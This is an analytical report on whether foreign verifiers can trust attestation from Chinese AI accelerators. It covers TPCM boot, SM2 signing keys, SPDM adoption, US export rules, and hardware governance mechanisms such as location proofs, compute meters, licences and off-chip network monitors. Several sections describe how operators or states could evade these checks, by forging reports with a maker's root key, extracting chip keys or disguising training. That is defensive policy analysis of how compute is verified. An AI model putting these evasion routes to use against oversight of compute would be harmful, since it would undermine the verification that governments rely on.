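China has its own designs for measured boot as well as its own algorithms. In the usual international design, the host's firmware takes the measurements and the TPM only stores and reports them, as TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* explains. A Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) is the Chinese counterpart of a TPM and uses China's algorithms. A Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) also takes measurements itself and can act on them. China calls an architecture built around a TPCM "Trusted Computing 3.0". openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* divides such a machine into a computing module, which does the ordinary work, and a protection module, which checks it.

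With a TPCM, the order is different:

1. The BMC powers on before the processor. On Kunpeng servers, Huawei puts the TPCM's firmware in a trusted core of the BMC.
2. The TPCM measures the BMC's own firmware and then the BIOS, with a TCM chip providing the cryptography.
3. It compares the results with the values that its policy allows.
4. If the BIOS doesn't match, the TPCM can keep the processor from starting.

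Huawei says this check finishes before the processor "gains execution rights". The paper *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT*, which is based on the Chinese national standard for TPCMs (GB/T 40650-2021), similarly describes a TPCM that controls the processor's power.

A TPCM whose policy lists only approved hashes could also block old but validly signed firmware, which ordinary secure boot may accept. Huawei offers "software trustlist control", which suggests the checks continue after start-up.

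This protects an honest owner well. It does less for a foreign verifier, because the owner or the maker would normally write the policy, and either could approve altered firmware. If the machine starts, the verifier can conclude only that its firmware satisfied that policy. The verifier still needs a signed record of what the TPCM measured, and has to trust that Huawei's BMC firmware measured correctly. It would also have to find out whether the TPCM measures the NPU's firmware as well as the host's.

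The verifier also cannot assume that a Kunpeng server has TPCM. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* lists TPCM as one of several technologies that customers can choose. According to the Trusted Computing Group, support for TCM and TPCM in KunpengSecL, Huawei's open attestation project, was still only planned in 2022.

### Who holds the keys?

A valid SM2 signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the report. As with any signature algorithm, whoever has the maker's root key can forge reports for accelerators that don't exist, so the verifier needs to know whether the Chinese state could obtain that key.

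No article in the Cryptography Law or the 2023 regulations orders chipmakers to deposit their signing keys with the state. The National People's Congress barred officials who supervise cryptography from demanding source code or other proprietary cryptographic information, but the law doesn't specify whether a signing key counts as such information. Inspectors can enter premises and copy relevant documents, and the state reviews how critical systems manage their keys. Knowing how a company manages its keys doesn't give the state those keys, but it would make them easier to obtain.

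China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the verifier more reason for concern. It obliges organisations to support and assist state intelligence work, and its wording is so broad that a company would find it hard to refuse a request for a key. No case of the Chinese state obtaining an accelerator maker's signing key appears to be public. A verifier could reasonably accept this risk if its adversary is a private company, but if the adversary is the Chinese government, the verifier shouldn't rely on a root key that one Chinese company holds alone.

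### Sending the reports abroad

A report also has to cross the border lawfully. One accelerator's report contains a chip identifier, some hashes and a nonce, none of which looks sensitive, but daily reports from 10,000 accelerators would show how large a cluster is and when it is out of service. Chinese authorities could classify those combined reports as "important data", which generally needs a government security assessment before export. Under rules from March 2024, a company doesn't have to seek this assessment for data that the authorities haven't identified as important. China's Data Security Law also requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body, which could affect some government verifiers.

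The operator could reduce the problem by keeping the full log in China and sending only a hash of it abroad each day. Inspectors could later read selected entries on site and use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten them. But the verifier could no longer check every signature as it arrives.

### Recognition and second signatures

A foreign verifier can accept a key certificate without a treaty by adding Huawei's or Hygon's root to its own list of trusted roots. Legal recognition matters if the attestation report has to count as evidence in a dispute. The 2023 regulations put the State Cryptography Administration in charge of the roots of China's electronic certification system and require it to promote mutual recognition of certification services, but they don't oblige any foreign state to reciprocate. For product approvals, China is outside the international Common Criteria recognition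 agreement, so the agreement doesn't require its members to accept a Chinese evaluation.

Two signatures on each report could satisfy both countries' rules. The chip would hold an SM2 key certified by its maker and an ECDSA key certified by a foreign authority, and would sign the same message with each:

M = nonce || measurements || H(SM2 public key || ECDSA public key)

The verifier would accept the report only if both signatures passed, so an attacker who broke one algorithm would still have to break the other. If the foreign authority had watched the chips generate their keys and registered those keys, the maker also couldn't invent extra chips later. But both keys would sit in the same security module, so if the firmware supplied a false hash, the chip would sign it with both keys. In a critical system, the ECDSA part would also need Chinese review.

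A simpler arrangement would keep SM2 as the only algorithm and have the foreign authority countersign each chip's SM2 certificate. It would offer the same protection against invented chips without adding new circuits or a second algorithm for Chinese officials to review. It wouldn't help if SM2 failed, but that is the less likely danger for now.

### When quantum computers arrive

A large enough quantum computer could compute the private key d from the public key P and forge any SM2 signature. It would break ECDSA in the same way, but SM3 and SM4 would lose only part of their safety margin. The United States published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. In February 2025, a Chinese institute for commercial cryptography standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. That programme does not appear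 to have produced a national signature standard yet.

A draft scheme combines China's SM2 with ML-KEM, an American standard for agreeing on encryption keys. testssl.sh's *Add support for RFC 8998 and draft-yang-tls-hybrid-sm2-mlkem* lets a testing tool recognise it. The scheme would protect the connection that carries an attestation report, but the report itself would still need a quantum-resistant signature.

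Attestation is less urgent than encryption in one respect. Someone can record encrypted data today and decrypt it in 2040, whereas a forged answer to a 2026 nonce would be useless by then if the verifier had logged the original. But accelerators last for years, and nobody can rewrite their boot ROM. If the ROM checks firmware with SM2 alone, anyone who breaks SM2 could sign firmware that the ROM would accept. Makers needn't wait for a new Chinese standard to fix this in new chips. They could have the ROM also check a hash-based signature, which relies only on the security of a hash function such as SM3.

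## Do Chinese chipmakers take part in attestation standards?

A foreign verifier can check an SM2 signature without Chinese help, but it must first know how to request a report from the chip and what each byte of the report means. Hygon publishes this information for its DCU, but Huawei doesn't for Ascend. A verifier could write its software once if all chipmakers followed a standard with a common way to query a chip, a common report format and a public test of whether a chip follows both.

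The leading candidate is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one component authenticate another and read its measurements. It comes from DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers. SPDM has also become an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*).

### An SPDM exchange, message by message

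The "requester" sends requests and the "responder" answers them. In an AI server, the requester would usually be software on the host or the BMC, and the responder would be the accelerator. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, describes a full exchange as follows.

1. The requester asks which versions of SPDM the accelerator supports, and the two settle on one.
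2. The requester asks about capabilities. An accelerator may be able to sign its measurements, report them only unsigned, or not report them at all.
3. The requester lists the algorithms it supports, and the accelerator picks one of each type. If they have no signature algorithm in common, authentication can't go ahead.
4. The requester asks for hashes of the accelerator's certificate chains and downloads any chain that it doesn't already have.
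5. The requester sends a challenge with a 32-byte nonce. The accelerator returns a signature and, on request, one hash that summarises its measurements.
6. The requester sends a new nonce and asks for the measurements themselves. They arrive in numbered blocks, with another signature if the requester wants one.

The signature in step 5 covers the earlier messages as well as the challenge:

signature = Sign(private key, messages from steps 1–4 || challenge || response)

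If an attacker on the connection deletes the stronger algorithms from the requester's list in step 3, the requester and the accelerator will have different records of the conversation, so the signature will fail verification.

The requester is inside the server in Shenzhen, so a verifier in Rotterdam isn't part of this exchange. To rule out a replay, the verifier has to supply the nonce itself and get a copy of every message the signature covers.

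### What a conforming chip could still leave out

SPDM addresses several of the weaknesses described earlier. A chip can report whether it can take fresh measurements, and if it can't, a requester that needs them has to reset the chip first. One numbered block is reserved for the device's mode, including debugging, and DMTF warns against trusting a device in a debug mode that exposes its keys. The certificates can also follow the DICE pattern, in which keys change with the firmware.

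But DMTF leaves the most important choices in SPDM to the device maker. Key generation and provisioning are outside the specification, which strongly recommends a unique key for each device but does not require one. The maker also decides what to report in 239 of the 254 numbered measurement blocks. An accelerator could therefore conform to SPDM while reporting only its first bootloader.

The available tests have similar limits. *SPDM V1 4*, a set of test scripts from the test equipment vendor SANBlaze, requests a device's version and capabilities and then offers it a long list of algorithms. Scripts like these can show that a chip follows the protocol, but they would also pass a chip that always returned the hash of approved firmware, whatever firmware it was running.

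Chinese cryptography is no obstacle to taking part, since SPDM 1.4.0 lists SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing messages and measurements, and SM4 in GCM mode for encrypting the connection. DMTF's reference code follows a slightly later revision, 1.4.1, which should still include the SM options because DMTF requires newer minor versions to keep the meaning of existing fields.

SPDM allows only one signature algorithm per connection, so a verifier would have to run the exchange twice to get both a Chinese SM2 signature and an ECDSA signature. The quantum-resistant algorithms SPDM lists are all US standards, although a future Chinese standard might use its separate fields for extra algorithms.

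### Members and drafters

A company can pay for membership in a standards body without sending anyone to meetings, and its engineers can help write a specification that its chips never follow. Membership is easier to establish than participation or adoption. A March 2026 copy of DMTF's *Members List* shows Lenovo on the board, with Huawei, Alibaba and the server makers H3C, IEIT and xFusion one level down as "Leadership" members. Huawei previously had a board seat, according to an undated DMTF announcement.

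SPDM 1.4.0, from May 2025, lists 41 contributors. Three work for Alibaba and three for Lenovo, but none work for Huawei, Hygon or Cambricon. Huawei's engineers may have commented without being named, but the list contains no evidence that the company played a large part in this version.

Evidence from the other bodies is older, so it shows interest at the time and not current membership:

- The Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM and DICE standards, announced that Huawei had joined its board, apparently in 2016. Taobao's software company, part of Alibaba, joined as a member that year.
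- The Confidential Computing Consortium (2019), a Linux Foundation project that promotes TEEs, named Alibaba and Huawei among its founding premier members in October 2019. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent were general members.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force has no company members, but Wei Pan of Huawei was one of the five people who wrote its attestation architecture of January 2023.

PCI-SIG maintains the PCIe standard and the TDISP protocol for protected devices. Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon cards carry vendor numbers of the kind PCI-SIG issues to members, so the three companies were presumably members when they got them. This is weak evidence that they helped draft the standards, since any company that sells PCIe cards needs a vendor number. A fuller survey would also cover the Open Compute Project, where companies share designs for data-centre hardware.

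Huawei has been close to the main international standards bodies for about a decade, so if Ascend lacks a standard attestation interface, the reason is probably not that Huawei is unaware of the standards.

### What US rules allow

Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon are on the US Entity List. When the US added Huawei in May 2019, American companies had to work out whether discussing a draft standard with its engineers counted as an export. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association briefly restricted Huawei's participation.

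BIS has since loosened the rules in three main steps. In June 2020 it let American companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it issued a broader authorisation for companies on the Entity List. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* describes this authorisation as covering specified items released for a "standards-related activity".

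Under the third step, in force since 18 July 2024, the export rules no longer cover certain technology and software released for standards work, whichever listed company receives it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024). BIS also widened its definition of standards work. It had received complaints about the earlier restrictions and didn't want export controls to "impede or jeopardize" US participation in standards bodies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024), issued a week later, corrected only unrelated Entity List text.

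Under the 2024 rule, a listed company can attend meetings, comment on drafts and receive covered technology for that purpose, if the standards body lets it. The exemption doesn't cover buying American chips or design tools, and private help with building a particular accelerator would be hard to fit within it. The rule was interim, so a company planning such work now should check for later changes.

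A Chinese chipmaker can follow SPDM without joining DMTF. DMTF publishes the specification for free and lets non-members reproduce it, though it warns that other companies' patents may apply. Membership mainly gives a company influence over the next version.

### The Chinese track

China's national committee for information technology standards, SAC/TC28, is the counterpart of the joint ISO and IEC committee in that field. In June 2026, its members included people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Hygon, H3C, Inspur and the processor maker Phytium, according to the *SACTC28 5th Committee Roster* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

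Huawei, Alibaba, H3C and Inspur (whose server business is now called IEIT) belong to both the Chinese committee and DMTF. China could adopt SPDM as a national standard, since it already has an ISO/IEC number, and TC28 would be a natural place to start. The roster doesn't show whether anyone there has proposed this.

Another national committee, TC260, handles cybersecurity standards, including those for TPCMs and TEEs. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, founded in 2014, promotes China's own trusted-computing designs.

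The most specific Chinese document for accelerators is CSAC's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), a voluntary standard that Huawei and Cambricon helped draft. To test for an identity certificate, the laboratory sends the chip an authentication request, but the standard doesn't specify a protocol. A chip could pass using SPDM or a private command that no foreign software recognises.

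The Chinese standard is stricter about cryptography. It requires a chip's cryptographic functions to meet at least the lowest level of GM/T 0008-2012, a Chinese standard for testing security chips, and the maker has to show a certificate from the state's commercial cryptography testing centre. A foreign SPDM test couldn't replace that certificate, so a maker that wanted recognition both in China and abroad would need both.

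The two tracks also share an institution, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is listed first among the Chinese standard's drafters. CESI's Zhou Ping chaired DMTF's China chapter, apparently around 2016, when Huawei and Inspur were also members. Alibaba is the clearest current link, because it had people working on SPDM 1.4.0 and its cloud business helped draft the Chinese standard.

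### Looking for SPDM in a Chinese accelerator

No public document appears to show that an Ascend chip supports SPDM. Hygon's DCU library uses its own driver call and report format, although a DCU could support SPDM through another connection, such as the one to the BMC. It is unclear whether chips from Cambricon and the smaller makers support SPDM.

Nvidia's documentation is an example of what would count as clear evidence. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists three generations of ConnectX network adapters and the BlueField-3 among the products that support SPDM over MCTP, a protocol for management traffic inside a server.

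The SPDM channel on Alibaba Cloud's confidential servers connects to a GPU with NVLink, Nvidia's interconnect, not a Chinese chip. Alibaba's engineers have helped write SPDM and used it in a commercial service. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, is a plausible candidate to build the first Chinese accelerator with SPDM, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

DMTF also lists companies that have adopted its standards, but a verifier shouldn't treat a listing as proof of adoption, because companies certify themselves and DMTF takes no responsibility for their claims.

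A laboratory with a card could quickly test whether it supports SPDM. SPDM can run over a PCIe feature called Data Object Exchange, and an ordinary Linux tool can show whether the card advertises that feature. The laboratory would then send the version request from step 1 over both PCIe and the server's management bus. A valid response would prove that the card supports at least some of SPDM. No response would be harder to interpret, because the maker might have switched SPDM off.

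### Does a verifier need one standard or a translator?

Different formats don't by themselves prevent cross-checking. The comparison below uses the DCU because Hygon is the only Chinese accelerator maker known to publish its format.

| Item | Hygon DCU report | SPDM measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's random value | 64 bytes of user data | 32-byte nonce |
| Measurements | One 32-byte value with no definition | Numbered blocks, with an optional list explaining them |
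| Debug state | No defined field | A reserved block |
| Certificates | From a local file or Hygon's server | From the device |
| Signature | Over the 252-byte report | Over a log of the exchange |

A translator would pad the verifier's 32-byte nonce to 64 bytes and pass it to the DCU. When the DCU returned its report, the translator would check the SM2 signature on the original 252 bytes and copy the chip identifier and measurement into the verifier's usual format.

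The verifier should run the translator itself. Once software rearranges the report's fields, Hygon's signature no longer matches, and the translator can't sign the new version as the DCU because it doesn't have the chip's key. If the operator ran the translator, the verifier would have to trust the operator's translation unless it also received the original report.

But translation can't supply information that the chip never reported. Software can't turn the DCU's single measurement into a list of firmware components, or work out afterwards whether debugging was on. No one can write a translator for Ascend until Huawei publishes its report format. So far, private and incomplete formats are a bigger obstacle than a rival Chinese standard, because the Chinese accelerator standard doesn't define a report. Its next version could require signed measurements over SPDM with SM2 and SM3, which would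 let chipmakers keep Chinese cryptography while giving foreign verifiers a format they already know.

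## Which governance features could these chips support?

A signed list of firmware hashes, in SPDM or any other format, is the simplest feature that AI governance proposals require of an accelerator. Other proposals would require the chip to prove its location, count its computations or stop working when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip components behind several of these mechanisms and ways to attack each one.

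Ansari bases the ratings on the most advanced public example of each mechanism, which is often Nvidia's H100, so a "near-term" rating doesn't mean Huawei or Hygon could deliver the feature soon. The last two columns below are judgements based on the chipmakers' public documents and the 910A prototype.

| Feature | What the chip needs | Ansari's rating | Ascend | Hygon DCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of firmware version | A protected key and a signed report of measurements | Near-term on commercial hardware; R&D to withstand a state | Claimed. Huawei may only need to publish the format. | Partly present. New firmware might add version numbers. |
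| Proof of location | Fast signed replies to random numbers | Near-term in software; R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Firmware at most, if the NPU has a signing key | Present. The DCU already signs 64 bytes on request. |
| Metering of computation | A counter that the owner can't alter | R&D | Firmware for a rough count, new silicon for a protected counter | Probably the same |
| Proof of workload | A signed record of the code that ran | R&D | Firmware, judging by the 910A prototype | Unknown. The report has no field for it. |
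| Limits on connecting chips | Links on which chips authenticate each other | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside equipment | Firmware for occasional checks; new silicon for full encryption on the 910A | Unknown |
| Expiring licences | The issuer's public key, a meter, protected memory and a way to slow the chip | R&D | Firmware for a weak version, new silicon for a strong one | Probably the same |

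### Location and metering

To locate a chip, a server in a known place sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If an accelerator replies to a server in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km from that server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Each extra millisecond, including time the chip spends signing its reply, adds 150 km to the limit. Hygon does not say how long the DCU takes to sign.

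An owner who relays the messages to a distant chip only adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to copy the chip's key to a machine near the server. Verifiers can also underestimate the distance if they assume typical internet speeds, because an owner with a direct private line could send messages faster. Assuming the speed of light avoids this error but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

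Most proposals for verifying a chip's location are meant to catch smuggled American chips. For an Ascend chip in China, the same method would show whether it was still near its declared data centre. China's armed forces would be very unlikely to accept this for their own chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state could take public responsibility for such chips without revealing exactly where they are.

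A meter can be as simple as a count of clock cycles, which limits how much computation a chip could have done:

operations ≤ clock cycles × maximum operations per cycle

A thousand accelerators that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round number for illustration, would need at least 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A trustworthy cycle count equal to 60 days of operation would therefore rule out a training run of that size on those chips alone.

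Firmware could sign readings from the performance counters that a chip already has. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because firmware can access them. A protected counter would need a new chip design. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips in use had the feature. If Huawei started now, it would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

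### Workloads, clusters and licences

A verifier might want to know only whether a chip is training a model, or also which data and code it used. In cooperative cloud data centres, software has recognised training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training, for example by adding pointless calculations.

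A signed version of the 910A prototype's task attestation would give stronger evidence. In another proposal, firmware would save and hash copies of the model's weights during training. Inspectors could later rerun a few segments of the training and check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. Ansari notes that these protocols aren't yet provably secure.

There are two main designs for limiting clusters. One fixes a group of chips, called a pod, and allows fast links only within it. One version of this design would keep traffic leaving the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. The other design gives every chip an adjustable limit on how many others it may connect to. Both require chips to verify each other's identities securely, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling who gets the keys. The 910A can't encrypt fast enough for this. Occasional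 identity checks would need less hardware but are easier to evade.

An owner could get around even a working limit on fast links by compromising only a few chips and using them to pass averaged training updates between pods. Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, which makes such limits less useful.

An operating licence is a signed message that lets one chip do a set amount of work. It contains the chip's identifier, so it won't work on another chip, and a serial number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions in some of its processors. The Hygon patent application for switching functions on and off with a chip-specific certificate covers part of this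 scheme.

It is hard to settle whose public key the chip should accept. The Chinese government is unlikely to let a foreign government shut down Chinese chips, and Ansari considers remote shutdown speculative for this political reason. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspected country could issue the licences itself, as long as the verifier can see them. The verifier would then have a record of permitted use but could not stop the chips.

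### Do 1,000 Ascend chips run the agreed firmware?

Suppose a foreign verifier and a Chinese operator agree that 1,000 Ascend accelerators will run firmware that logs every job. Suppose also that Huawei has published its root certificate and report format, which it hasn't done in reality, and that both sides have read the firmware's source code, compiled it separately and obtained the same hash. The evidence then passes through seven steps.

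| Step | What the verifier can check | Whose word it must take |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The factory puts a secret key in each chip's fuses | Nothing from a distance | Huawei's, that every key is different and nobody kept a copy |
| 2. Huawei certifies the matching public key | The certificate leads to Huawei's root | Huawei's, that the key belongs to a real Ascend chip |
| 3. The operator lists its chips | The list has 1,000 different identifiers | The operator's, that it has no others |
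| 4. The boot code hashes the firmware | The hash matches the agreed version | Huawei's, that the chip runs the code it hashed |
| 5. The firmware runs for weeks | Later measurements, if the chip takes them | Huawei's, that nobody can change the code between measurements |
| 6. The chip signs the nonce and the hash | The signature and the nonce | Nobody's, if step 1 is sound |
| 7. The firmware signs its log | Nobody has altered the log since | Huawei's, that no job can bypass the logging |

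The verifier has to trust unverified claims from Huawei five times and from the operator once. Only step 6 relies solely on mathematics, and even that step fails if someone has a copy of the key.

On-site inspections could replace some of this trust. A thousand chips are few enough to count, and Harack and colleagues mention gluing glitter onto each chip and photographing the pattern as a cheap way to mark them. The pattern is hard to reproduce. Inspectors could then query the chips one at a time to confirm that each key is in a real accelerator. This would stop Huawei from listing chips that don't exist, but it wouldn't show whether the factory had copied the keys.

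After the visit, the verifier could send each chip a new nonce every few seconds. An owner would then struggle to take a chip to a laboratory unnoticed. However, accelerators often fail, so if 12 chips stopped responding one night, the verifier couldn't tell whether they had broken or someone was tampering with them. It would therefore need the right to send inspectors back.

Step 3 relies on the operator's word, which is harder to replace. The list would cover only about one in 1,500 of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but another 1,000 chips could be hidden in an ordinary-looking data centre.

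### Operator, owner, maker and state

How much Huawei's word is worth depends on whom the verifier suspects.

The data-centre operator controls the software on the host and may want to hide a customer's job or save money by skipping logging. It can load old firmware, replay reports or leave chips off the list. If secure boot works and the key is protected, attestation signed by the chip maker defeats old firmware and replayed reports. Inspectors have to find any unlisted chips.

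The owner can also take chips apart. Ansari considers power measurements and voltage disturbances to be within reach of well-funded private groups, whereas editing a chip's circuits takes a specialised laboratory. But if each chip has its own key, stealing one key lets the owner forge reports for only one chip. If c is the cost of extracting a key, forging n chips costs

n × c

If extracting each chip's unique key cost $20,000, for example, extracting the keys from 1,000 chips would cost $20 million. Attestation constrains the owner as long as extraction stays expensive. That protection would be lost if the chips shared a key or had a flaw that software could exploit on every chip.

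With the root key, Huawei can certify 1,000 chips that don't exist almost as easily as one. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because all the signatures would be valid.

Attestation signed by the chip's maker can't constrain a state that can direct the maker, because the state can use the maker's key to sign false attestations. A company might refuse to sign them because it could lose foreign customers if discovered, but the state has less to fear from lost sales and more to gain from hidden computing power. The state can also order the operator to lie about undeclared chips and keep inspectors out.

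Huawei's attestation reports would still be useful in some agreements. If Beijing wanted to enforce a limit on its own companies, the reports could help it catch violators. A foreign government could also use them if it believed Beijing was sincere and feared only that some companies would cheat.

### A second root of trust

If another party held a second root of trust, an attestation would need that party's signature as well as Huawei's. A foreign authority that registered the chips' keys could rule out attestations from chips that don't exist, but both signatures would still depend on hashes from Huawei's boot code.

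A second root of trust helps more if it takes its own measurements. *CCxTrust* combines separate measurements from a host computer's TPM and its processor's protected area into one report. In a prototype on an AMD server, this made attestation 24% more efficient, but the protected TPM ran about 16% slower than an ordinary one. For Ascend, the second root would have to observe the accelerator's work directly, which a TPM on the host can't do.

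### Watching the chip from outside

Harack and colleagues propose putting monitoring hardware on the network links instead of in the accelerator. Applied to an Ascend data centre, the scheme would work like this:

1. A device on each link hashes the data that passes through it and sends the hashes to the verifier. The data itself stays in China.
2. The operator stores the data.
3. The verifier later chooses a few periods at random, and the operator sends the data from those periods, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
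4. Software there confirms that the data matches the hashes, checks whether the computation followed the rules, and releases only the result.

A verifier that uses off-chip devices to monitor network traffic doesn't need Huawei's key. A hidden function in the NPU might still run, but its results would have to leave over a monitored link. The devices also don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build them together or inspect them afterwards. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design and deploy, though they say the difficulty and cost of hashing network traffic at scale are unknown.

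This scheme relies on physical inspection instead of trust in the maker. Inspectors have to confirm that no unmonitored cable or small transmitter carries data out, and cameras and other sensors have to continue the monitoring after the inspectors leave. The neutral data centre would probably also need some Ascend chips, because different accelerators round numbers slightly differently and a rerun on other chips might not match exactly.

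A state could still obstruct the system by barring inspectors or cutting the power, but the verifier would notice. This is the system's main advantage over maker-signed reports, which a state could forge without leaving a trace. Ansari recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which cheating need not be impossible as long as it leaves evidence.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the monitor closer to the chip. A small open-source processor would sit between the accelerator and everything else, with a sealed case around both. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and permanently disable the accelerator. The case could in principle hold an Ascend chip that the verifier doesn't trust. But the processor would have to keep up with the accelerator's links, and Ansari calls the effect on speed an open question. Petrie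 and colleagues planned a demonstration unit for under $5,000, but it isn't meant to meet all their security requirements.

No country could change the monitor's rules alone, because a firmware update would need signatures from k of n parties. For example, China and the United States might hold two keys each and a neutral body one, with four of the five needed for an update. Neither country could then impose a rule, even with the neutral body's help, but either could block one. If the chips need regular updates to keep running, blocking could stop them, so Petrie and colleagues would let them fall back on a basic set of rules agreed in advance.

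### Open designs and destroyed samples

An open root of trust lets both sides see what the circuit should be, but someone still has to check that the factory built it that way. Harack and colleagues know of no way to fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors could therefore destructively examine a random sample and use the results to estimate how likely the remaining chips are to match the design.

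For the 1,000 Ascend chips, the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip would be:

| Altered chips | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. Sampling works against a factory or owner that alters many chips, but works badly if one altered chip is enough to cheat, for example as a bridge between two pods. It also can't reveal a hidden function that Huawei put into every chip, because the laboratory would have no clean design for comparison.

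Sampling makes much more sense for a small monitoring chip with an open design, made on an older process. The laboratory would know what each circuit should look like, each sample would cost far less than an accelerator, and Puschner and colleagues' imaging was most reliable on older processes. The verifier could then skip examining the Ascend chip, provided that the monitor captured all data entering and leaving it.

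### American chips and the view from Beijing

A Chinese official could fairly reply that American chips in American data centres put China in the same position. Nvidia holds the root key for its accelerators, the US government can put pressure on Nvidia, and outsiders can't inspect the whole chip. With an Ascend chip in Shenzhen or an Nvidia chip in Virginia, the maker, the owner and the government could all work together against the verifier.

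By contrast, an American verifier has reason to believe reports from an Nvidia chip in Shenzhen, because Nvidia is unlikely to lie for a Chinese owner. The owner worries that the chip might spy on it or shut down, as Beijing alleged the H20 could.

Both countries have this problem, but that doesn't make either country's reports more believable. Fear of retaliation wouldn't keep them honest either, because a good forgery passes every check and the other country wouldn't know it had been deceived.

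Symmetry changes the bargaining, because Washington can hardly ask Beijing to accept reports signed by Nvidia while refusing those signed by Huawei. Each government needs a device that reports accurately on the other's chips, and each will allow such a device into its own data centres only if it is sure the device won't leak secrets. A monitor that either country built alone would fail one of these tests, so both have reason to build one together. American and Soviet teams cooperated in this way on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

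Accelerators that China designs and manufactures itself will have governance features only if Beijing or the makers want them. Ansari argues that governments could require such features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but this concentration gives foreigners little leverage over China's own accelerators. Symmetry also gives Beijing a reason to want the features, because in return for allowing monitors in its own data centres, it could ask to place the same monitors in American ones.
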